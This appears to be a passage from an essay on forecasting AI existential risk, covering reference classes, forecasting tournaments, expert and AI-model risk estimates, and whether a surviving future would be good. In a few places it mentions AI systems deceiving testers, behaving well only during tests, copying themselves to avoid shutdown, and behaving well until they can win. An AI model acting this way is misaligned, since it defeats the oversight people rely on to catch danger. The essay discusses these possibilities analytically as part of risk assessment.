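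Kokotajlo objects that the other methods get undeserved credibility from studies of real reference classes. Flyvbjerg's data on railways do not show that strange ideas are usually false, or that a crowd of experts is usually right. He thinks each method has its uses, but wants people to name the one they are using. He treats analogy as a weaker version of the reference class, with fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, most of the supposed reference classes for the far future are analogies.

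The table sets out five of them, using AI as the example of a new technology.

| Past cases | What they suggest | Where the likeness breaks |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers | Slow change, with serious harms that people can mostly correct | None of them could make plans or run the factories that adopted it |
| Changes of growth mode, such as farming and industry | Growth tens or hundreds of times faster, with heavy losses for some groups | There are very few cases, and people were in charge each time |
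| Weapons of mass destruction | A race between states, several near misses and no extinction so far | The makers intended these weapons to destroy, and people decide whether to use them |
| Predictions of apocalypse | Almost certainly a false alarm | Many had no testable reasoning behind them, and nobody could record a true prediction of extinction |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | A high risk of extinction or dependence | Nobody designed humans to serve other species or tested them first |

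The last class is the most alarming. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Most large mammals in Australia and the Americas also disappeared after people arrived, although scientists disagree about how much the climate contributed. Some species, such as chickens, became far more numerous than their wild ancestors, but most chickens live in factory farms. If this were the right comparison, survival would not guarantee a good future.

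None of the five classes gives a probability by itself. Laplace's rule, for instance, gives a 1% chance that the next prophecy will come true after 100 have failed. It also gives a 25% risk of extinction from the next change of growth mode, mainly because it is based on only two past changes, neither of which caused an extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest current case for the first class. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. They reject treating it as something like a separate species, and they think people can stay in control of it without any scientific breakthrough.

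Their argument starts from the difference between inventing a technology and using it. After an invention, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first bought electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines and retrained their workers, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

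Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delays with AI, especially where mistakes are serious. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

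Slow adoption would give people time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, once competed by cutting corners on safety, until regulators made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went less well, because harm from a news feed is much harder to prove than harm from a car.

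Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. Testing is a weaker safeguard if a system behaves well only during tests, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Yudkowsky would reply that engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

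Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how AI will spread, but they agree with Yudkowsky that no useful reference class exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They say published estimates are personal judgements. They also show how much the choice of comparison matters. For accidents with civilian AI, they think nuclear power is a better comparison than the more common one, nuclear weapons, which caused an arms race. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors, because the damage from an accident would fall mostly on their own people, and public opposition held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so it gives little reassurance about the uses that most resemble weapons.

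Critics dispute the comparison for several reasons. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems can eventually replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which could explain why they believe it but is not evidence that they are wrong. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, objects that evolution had no reason to make humans as good as possible at tasks like forecasting. He also considers it crucial whether AI will speed up its own development.

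In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so AI alone should be compared with people using AI. They don't expect AI to become superintelligent by improving itself, because the main obstacles are outside the software, in regulations, institutions and the time it takes to run experiments on people. They argue that neither a breakthrough in AI's abilities nor a disappointing product should therefore change anyone's mind about their view.

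The disagreement depends on whether people or AI would do the slow work of adopting a new technology. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. AI that could do most of this work would remove some of the delay, but it couldn't speed up a court case or a ten-year medical trial nearly as much. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves, which is called recursive self-improvement. That concession matters more now because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

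### Combining the classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between the classes can weight each one by the probability that it is the right guide. The weights and risks below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Right comparison | Weight | Risk of existential catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Changes of growth mode | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
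| Displaced species | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.6% |

About two thirds of the total comes from the class that the forecaster trusts least. Assuming no risk from general-purpose technologies would lower the total only to 4.5%, while moving ten percentage points of weight from that class to displaced species would raise it to about 7.6%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that AI is a normal technology and still estimate a substantial risk, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that it isn't.

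The forecaster can then apply Bayes' rule to evidence about the particular danger. A risk of 4.6% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 21. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 21, or a risk of about 19%. The same evidence should also raise the weight on displaced species, the class with the highest risk, from 10% to about 19%, and lower the weight on general-purpose technologies from 60% to about 51%.

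The method of averaging matters too. Adding up weighted probabilities makes sense if exactly one of the classes is the right guide and the forecaster doesn't know which. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which is closer to treating each class as an opinion that is partly right. With the same inputs, that gives a risk of 0.6%, or about 3% after updating on the evidence. Much of the difference between 3% and 19% comes from the averaging rule, but a reader who sees only the final figure couldn't know that.

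Kokotajlo warns against mixing inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, and says research on forecasting tournaments does not support the practice. His criticism applies here, because no data set shows that displaced species should get a weight of 10% instead of 2% or 40%. The calculation is still useful because it shows which judgement a disagreement depends on. If two people accept all the risks in the table but differ about the last weight, they should discuss that weight next.

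The classes also overlap. Electricity and computers spread during the industrial period, so the first two rows partly describe the same history, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between two separate records. Someone could also add a row for how unlikely it is to live at the most influential time in history, but they would need to check that they hadn't already counted this doubt by lowering the weights on the more dramatic classes.

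Counting the same evidence twice can badly distort the estimated risk. Suppose the forecaster initially gave displaced species a weight of 2% and general-purpose technologies 68%, which puts the risk at about 2.2%. An experiment then shows an AI system deceiving the people who test it, and the full effect of this evidence is a Bayes factor of 5. The correct new risk is about 10%. If the forecaster first uses the experiment to raise the weight on displaced species to 10%, and then uses it again to multiply the odds by 5, the answer is 19%.

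## What forecasters say and whether their record can be trusted

A forecaster who mixes reference classes has to weight them by judgement, so it would help to know whose judgement has been good. Since 2022, researchers have asked several large groups, including people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, for their probabilities of catastrophe. The answers differ enormously, and months of argument have done little to narrow the differences.

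### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 specialists in existential risk and subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Another 80 participants were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons, and then debated and revised their forecasts in teams. The institute offered money for persuading others.

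The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the main results. A "catastrophe" here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
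| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, but the ratios between their extinction estimates were similar for AI and nuclear war. The specialists' figure was about eight times higher for AI and about seven times higher for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the gap may therefore come from differences in how readily people believe humanity could die out, rather than from anything the specialists knew about AI.

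The specialists were also not a random sample of experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about extinction for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Within most groups, individual estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from 0% to about 75% (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*), so the medians hide most of the disagreement.

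Even the format of the question can greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The examples printed beside the question may have caused some of the difference. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. But the tournament did not test this, and an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate several hundredfold.

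Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on slow written comments between mostly anonymous team members. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the event was too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong answer. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

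Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the institute instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because most participants gave low estimates and people tend to assume that others agree with them. Someone with a high estimate would therefore probably predict the others' answers badly, even if the estimate were correct.

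### The first scores

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The first three rows of the table below are standard tests of AI models.

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
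| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result favours the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65. But the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of each result, so the true combined Bayes factor is probably much closer to the factor for a single question.

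The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the specialists were again further off. A habit of expecting fast technological change would explain why the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

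Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules.

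The institute had hoped that scores on early questions, such as those about AI benchmarks and hydrogen prices, would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But it found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, including extinction.

The surprise about AI still gives superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates. During the tournament, they said their probability of extinction by AI would rise more than fourfold, to about 1%, if AI as capable as people arrived by 2070. Anyone who now thinks that is likely, and otherwise trusts the superforecasters, should use a figure near 1%, which is still only a third of the specialists' 2022 estimate.

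### Why more debate did not help

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time for each participant. Its "Roots of Disagreement" study brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their median forecasts do not measure expert opinion in general. Over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

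The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives two groups' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. The sceptics started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The worried group went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

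Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

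The answer to a single question rarely brings worried and sceptical forecasters close together. For example, a worried forecaster whose estimate is 25% might see a 20% chance of an answer that would lower it to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, as it must be, because anyone who expects future evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. In the study's example of a sceptic, an estimate of 1% would rise to 3.4% on alarming news and otherwise fall to 0.4%. Either answer would leave the two people far apart.

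When two sides start from such different odds, evidence can widen the gap between them even if they interpret it the same way. If both saw something that they agreed was ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.12% to 1.2% and the median worried participant's from 20% to 71%.

Each side seems to have taken its starting odds from the reference class it preferred. Sceptics began from how slowly the world usually changes, whereas the worried group began from the species that died out when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

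Much of the dispute was about timing. Nearly everyone expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than the existential catastrophe they had disagreed about, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement. Someone who cares about the far future may still find the sceptics' 30% more important than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

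### Forecasts in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a fixed group of people for new forecasts every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk.

In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks leading AI models similar questions every week. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. The table takes results for both projects from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and uses the same 10% threshold for catastrophe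 as the tournament.

| Event | LEAP experts | AIRO models |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The experts' 10% for any catastrophe by 2100 is close to what superforecasters said in 2022 and half of what specialists said then. Since 2022, AI has advanced much faster than forecasters expected, so specialists are unlikely to have lowered their estimates in response to the news. LEAP's panel contains different people, chosen for their knowledge of AI and its effects, whereas the tournament looked for specialists in existential risk.

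The AI models' estimates are closer to those of the 2022 specialists. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, which is a good reason to take these forecasts seriously. But success on questions that researchers can already score may not carry over to forecasts for 2100, just as it did not identify the best long-range forecasters in the tournament. The models also learned from human writing and can look up earlier estimates, so their answers are not an independent check on human forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models. Even so, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

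The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports LEAP experts' forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the figures are 5% and 10%. Both optimists and pessimists reasoned that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

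Surveys that set a lower threshold for catastrophe produce much higher risk estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The University of Queensland (2026), which helped run the survey, explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack that killed nobody would therefore count if it caused large enough financial losses.

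Expert panels disagree even when their thresholds are similar. The median expert in LEAP gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance overall. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that experts in the other survey put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030. The chance that at least one of that survey's 24 risks leads to catastrophe cannot be lower than that, and it would be about 85% if 18 of them were independent and each had a 10% chance. The risks overlap, so 85% is too high, but the second panel is clearly more worried. This may be partly because it counted political harms as well as deaths and damage.

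### Warnings from AI researchers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If that risk builds up evenly between those dates, it reaches about 0.8% by the autumn of 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. His estimate is more than ten times higher, and for a more extreme event.

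Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of losing control of AI, not specifically of extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of this happening, catastrophically and irreversibly, "in the very near term". In the AIRO models' forecast, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%. That forecast would not count a loss of control that killed few people, so the warning and the forecast could both be right, but they seem to imply very different near futures.

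Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently gave a range of 10% to 20% but said that anyone who offers such a probability is making "a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recounts a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks disaster from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

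News reports are often unclear about what such numbers refer to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given estimates of up to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, while Scribner describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. These could be very different forecasts, because a catastrophe might leave most people alive.

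People who work on AI safety know AI systems in detail, but people who already feared AI are also more likely to choose that work. Shendruk adds that companies can benefit from making their products sound powerful, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. These are reasons to be suspicious of an estimate given without evidence, but they don't show that the estimate is too high.

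A survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026 found that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This does not show that most of them expect disaster, since people may want action against a risk they think is small. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

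### What a track record can show

The best evidence on very long forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 he asked experts to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, including which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. The last outcomes were not known until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

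Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but had no advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts covered longer periods on the subjects where expertise had not helped with shorter ones. So expertise can sometimes help people predict events decades ahead, which is more than many critics of forecasting would expect.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a crude test of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for participants to think. They chose slow-moving subjects, on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so that forecasting would be neither hopeless nor trivial. Human extinction has never happened, and a transformation by AI might happen quickly, so good results on these questions are weak evidence that anyone can predict either one.

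Researchers can check whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent without waiting to see what happens. For example, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century, but when asked to work this out, some people repeat the yearly figure and answer 1%, while others add up the years and answer 100%.

LEAP's medians pass this test of coherence. They imply a risk of AI-caused catastrophe of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year throughout the century. The AIRO medians imply about 0.1% a year until the end of 2030, almost 0.3% a year from then until 2050, and about 0.14% a year afterwards. These are coherent too, provided the models are predicting that the middle period will be the most dangerous. But a coherent set of forecasts can still be ten times too high or too low.

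Tetlock's usual method is to state a forecast precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford objects that this does not work well if the prediction is that everyone will die. The 2023 study's definition of an unrecoverable collapse creates a further problem, because it requires the population to stay below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Open Philanthropy notes that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check if reliable data are no longer available decades later.

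Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about which group forecasts better. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave survival a 99% chance and the median specialist gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a Bayes factor of only 1.05. Forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people are easier to score, because most people would survive it. Specialists gave such a catastrophe a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 9%, so if it happened, it would favour the specialists by a factor of 2.2.

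Smaller harms are common enough to provide more evidence. Besides the largest disasters, the AIRO models forecast AI incidents that kill about a thousand people or cost about a billion pounds, and Harford accepts that these might be evidence about larger risks. The connection is strongest when the same process produces small and large events, as seems to happen with wars. It is weaker if the worst disaster would come from an AI system that behaves well until it can win, because the record might then look reassuring until the disaster happens.

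Scores on smaller harms also can't distinguish forecasters who make the same predictions. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 near-term questions. LEAP's superforecasters even gave a slightly higher chance than its experts, 70% against 62%, that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. If such an event happens, it will do little to show which group judges the larger risks better.

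On the questions that researchers could score, the tournament's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical participant. Shendruk argues that combining experts' guesses about extinction only turns many baseless numbers into one, but this result shows that the argument is too strong as a general point about forecasting. Still, averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so when nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in 2022, the median did too.

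More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that Bostrom will have said by then that AI with general human abilities exists. If he has, the result will favour the specialists' view of the speed of AI progress by a Bayes factor of 9. Whether such AI is likely to kill people is a separate question, and the sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more to change their minds.

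## If humanity survives, will its future be good

Nearly all the forecasts researchers have collected are about whether a catastrophe will happen, so they don't cover how good the future will be if it doesn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that people who discuss the future often treat extinction and utopia as the only possibilities. Humanity could also survive, spread into space and create far more suffering than Earth contains today.

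The simplest outside view assumes that the future will resemble the present. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, imagine a humanity much like today's settling other planets, and ask whether the lives there would be good on balance. Human lives probably would be good, because most people say they are fairly content. Factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives, though people may stop farming them. The lives of wild animals are much harder to judge. For every person, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, and most small animals die soon after birth.

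Their model of this future gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts as a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. Nobody knows which rule is better, and changing other assumptions in the model can also change whether the total is positive or negative. Someone making this estimate a few centuries ago might not have thought of counting animals at all, and people today may be missing something equally important.

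### Good intentions and harmful side effects

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill takes the inside view and bases his optimism on what people want. People often pursue things because they are good, but rarely because they are bad. Sadists exist, but most harm is a by-product of some other aim. A company that pollutes a river wants to sell its product, and would usually be glad to do so without polluting. As technology makes it easier for people to get what they want, the future should contain more of what they value, and very few people will use that power to make the world as bad as possible. MacAskill thinks the worst possible futures are more bad than the best are good, but that the best are much more likely.

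This asymmetry of intentions is a good argument against expecting a future deliberately designed to be horrible. It is a weaker argument against expecting harmful side effects, which can be enormous. For example, people built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and animals suffer as a side effect.

Anthis (2022) shows in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* that this example can support either side. If the suffering of farm animals is unintended, that fits MacAskill's claim that people want good more than bad, though it also suggests that intentions matter less than he hopes. But people know about the suffering and could end it, so one could also call it intended. Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, worries most about beings that can suffer but have no power to protect themselves. Trade and cooperation mainly protect those who have something to offer. Future societies might create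 huge numbers of digital minds to do their work, and those minds could be as powerless as farm animals are now.

Some future harm might also be deliberate. Anthis mentions war games, revenge, and threats to torture digital copies of a rival unless the rival gives up territory. Someone could make such a threat without enjoying cruelty, but if the threat worked, they would not need to carry it out.

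Anthis lists arguments for and against a good future and scores each one. Combining his own and other people's scores in different ways gives a highly negative total about 30% of the time, a weakly negative one 40% of the time and a weakly positive one 30% of the time. These percentages show how often the combinations gave each result, not how likely good and bad futures are. Anthis also warns that the arguments overlap. For instance, past progress is partly a result of good intentions. The scores are too subjective to show that the future will be bad, but combining them almost never gave the highly positive total that the usual case for prioritizing extinction prevention relies on.

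The asymmetry also depends on our descendants wanting roughly what we want. They may not if they can redesign their own minds. People who made themselves less fearful might become more impulsive, and these more impulsive people would then choose the next change. After many such changes, what people want today would be a poor guide to what their descendants want.

### How Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a positive total

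Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to allow for descendants with strange goals by comparing what future decision-makers will want with what we would want after long reflection and with much better information. The two could agree, be unrelated, or be exact opposites. There are far more ways for goals to be unrelated to ours than to be the opposite of them. So if future goals drift, it will probably be towards things we find pointless, and deliberate action should still do more good than harm on average.

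Indifference could still be terrible for powerless beings, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that these may far outnumber the powerful. But they argue that, for the same resources, a mind designed to be happy would probably contain much more happiness than a mind designed for work would contain suffering. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on very happy minds and 99% on workers that suffer slightly. The total is positive if, per unit of resources, the workers' suffering is less than 1/99 as intense as the happy minds' happiness. If it is a tenth as intense, total suffering exceeds total happiness almost tenfold, so a little concern for the workers would matter a great deal.

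Even someone unsure whether settling space would be good might want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz find this benefit fairly small. In a model where the future's value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option not to settle space adds only 0.07. Descendants wise and unselfish enough to use that option would probably have settled space humanely anyway, while cruel or indifferent ones would settle it regardless.

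They put more weight on what would happen without us. If humanity died out, another species on Earth might eventually develop a civilisation, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. Such civilisations would probably share fewer of our values. Suppose a pessimist assigns human expansion a value of −10 and thinks that, if we died out, there would be a 50% chance of another civilisation expanding, with a value of −15. Extinction then has an expected value of −7.5, so it prevents only 2.5 units of harm instead of 10. Work against extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate, which could also improve the future.

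Overall, they conclude that reducing extinction risk has a positive expected value on most views that judge actions by their consequences, and is roughly neutral on others. The main argument assumes that the far future matters morally, that we can add up the welfare of different beings, and that creating a happy being is good in itself. Someone who rejects the last assumption but still thinks creating a miserable being is bad will count the harms of expansion and very few of the benefits.

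### How much suffering counts

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. He deliberately leaves happiness out of the estimate, so someone could accept it and still expect a wonderful future. For example, if the population grew a thousandfold while the share of miserable lives fell by 90%, there would be a hundred times as many miserable lives.

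Tomasik describes several ways this could happen. Settlers might make other planets habitable and fill them with wild animals, many of which would die painfully soon after birth. Advanced AI might run on vast numbers of small learning programs that experience something like pain, and simulations could also contain suffering. People might also use their technology to rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any. Even if such animals are common, a civilisation could cause more suffering than it relieved. Life on a planet's surface uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run so many minds that this would be true even if only a small share of them suffered.

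Tomasik also considers the possibility that aliens would settle space if we did not, but gives it less weight than Brauner and Grosse-Holz do. Suppose expansion guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering and alien expansion causes 1. If there is a 50% chance that humans lose control to something as bad as the aliens, expansion from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. Expansion from Earth then reduces suffering on average only if the chance of aliens coming in our place is above 75%, which he finds hard to believe. The inputs are invented, and he remains unsure whether expansion from Earth would be worse than the alternative.

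Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop space colonisation. He thinks people who care most about suffering would probably fail, and could achieve more by accepting expansion in return for safeguards. People who disagree about the value of the future could still agree on this compromise.

Even if everyone agreed that a future would contain 100 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering, they could still disagree about its value for purely moral reasons.

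| Weight of one unit of suffering, compared with one of happiness | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 100 | −400 |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively gives bad things such as suffering 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones, which leaves this future clearly positive. On the view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, this future is negative if any of the 5 units of suffering are extreme. People can also disagree about how many units to put in the table, because suffering and happiness have no natural common unit. Anthis defines the units to have equal weight, but notes that people tend to judge the most intense pains as larger than the most intense pleasures. This judgement could be included in the number of units or in their weight, but including it in both would count it twice.

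The weight given to suffering matters less when a future contains less of it. If the imagined future had 0.05 units of suffering instead of 5, it would be positive at any weight below 2,000.

### Why a good future could fall far short

*Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, asks how close a surviving civilisation would come to the best future it could achieve. In one essay, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and little animal suffering. Most people would be delighted with this, but they argue that it might have only a small fraction of the value that was possible.

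A future could fall far short of its potential by being too small. If twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what it could, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But a very large civilisation could also go wrong without its citizens noticing. It might treat digital minds as property even though they deserve rights, or give them votes and lose what was distinctively valuable about human society. It might fill space with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, even though a good life requires both. Or, if only bliss matters, it might waste most of its resources on friendship and knowledge.

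Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may work like a product of such factors. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02, because one serious error removes nearly all the value. Similarly, severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going very well.

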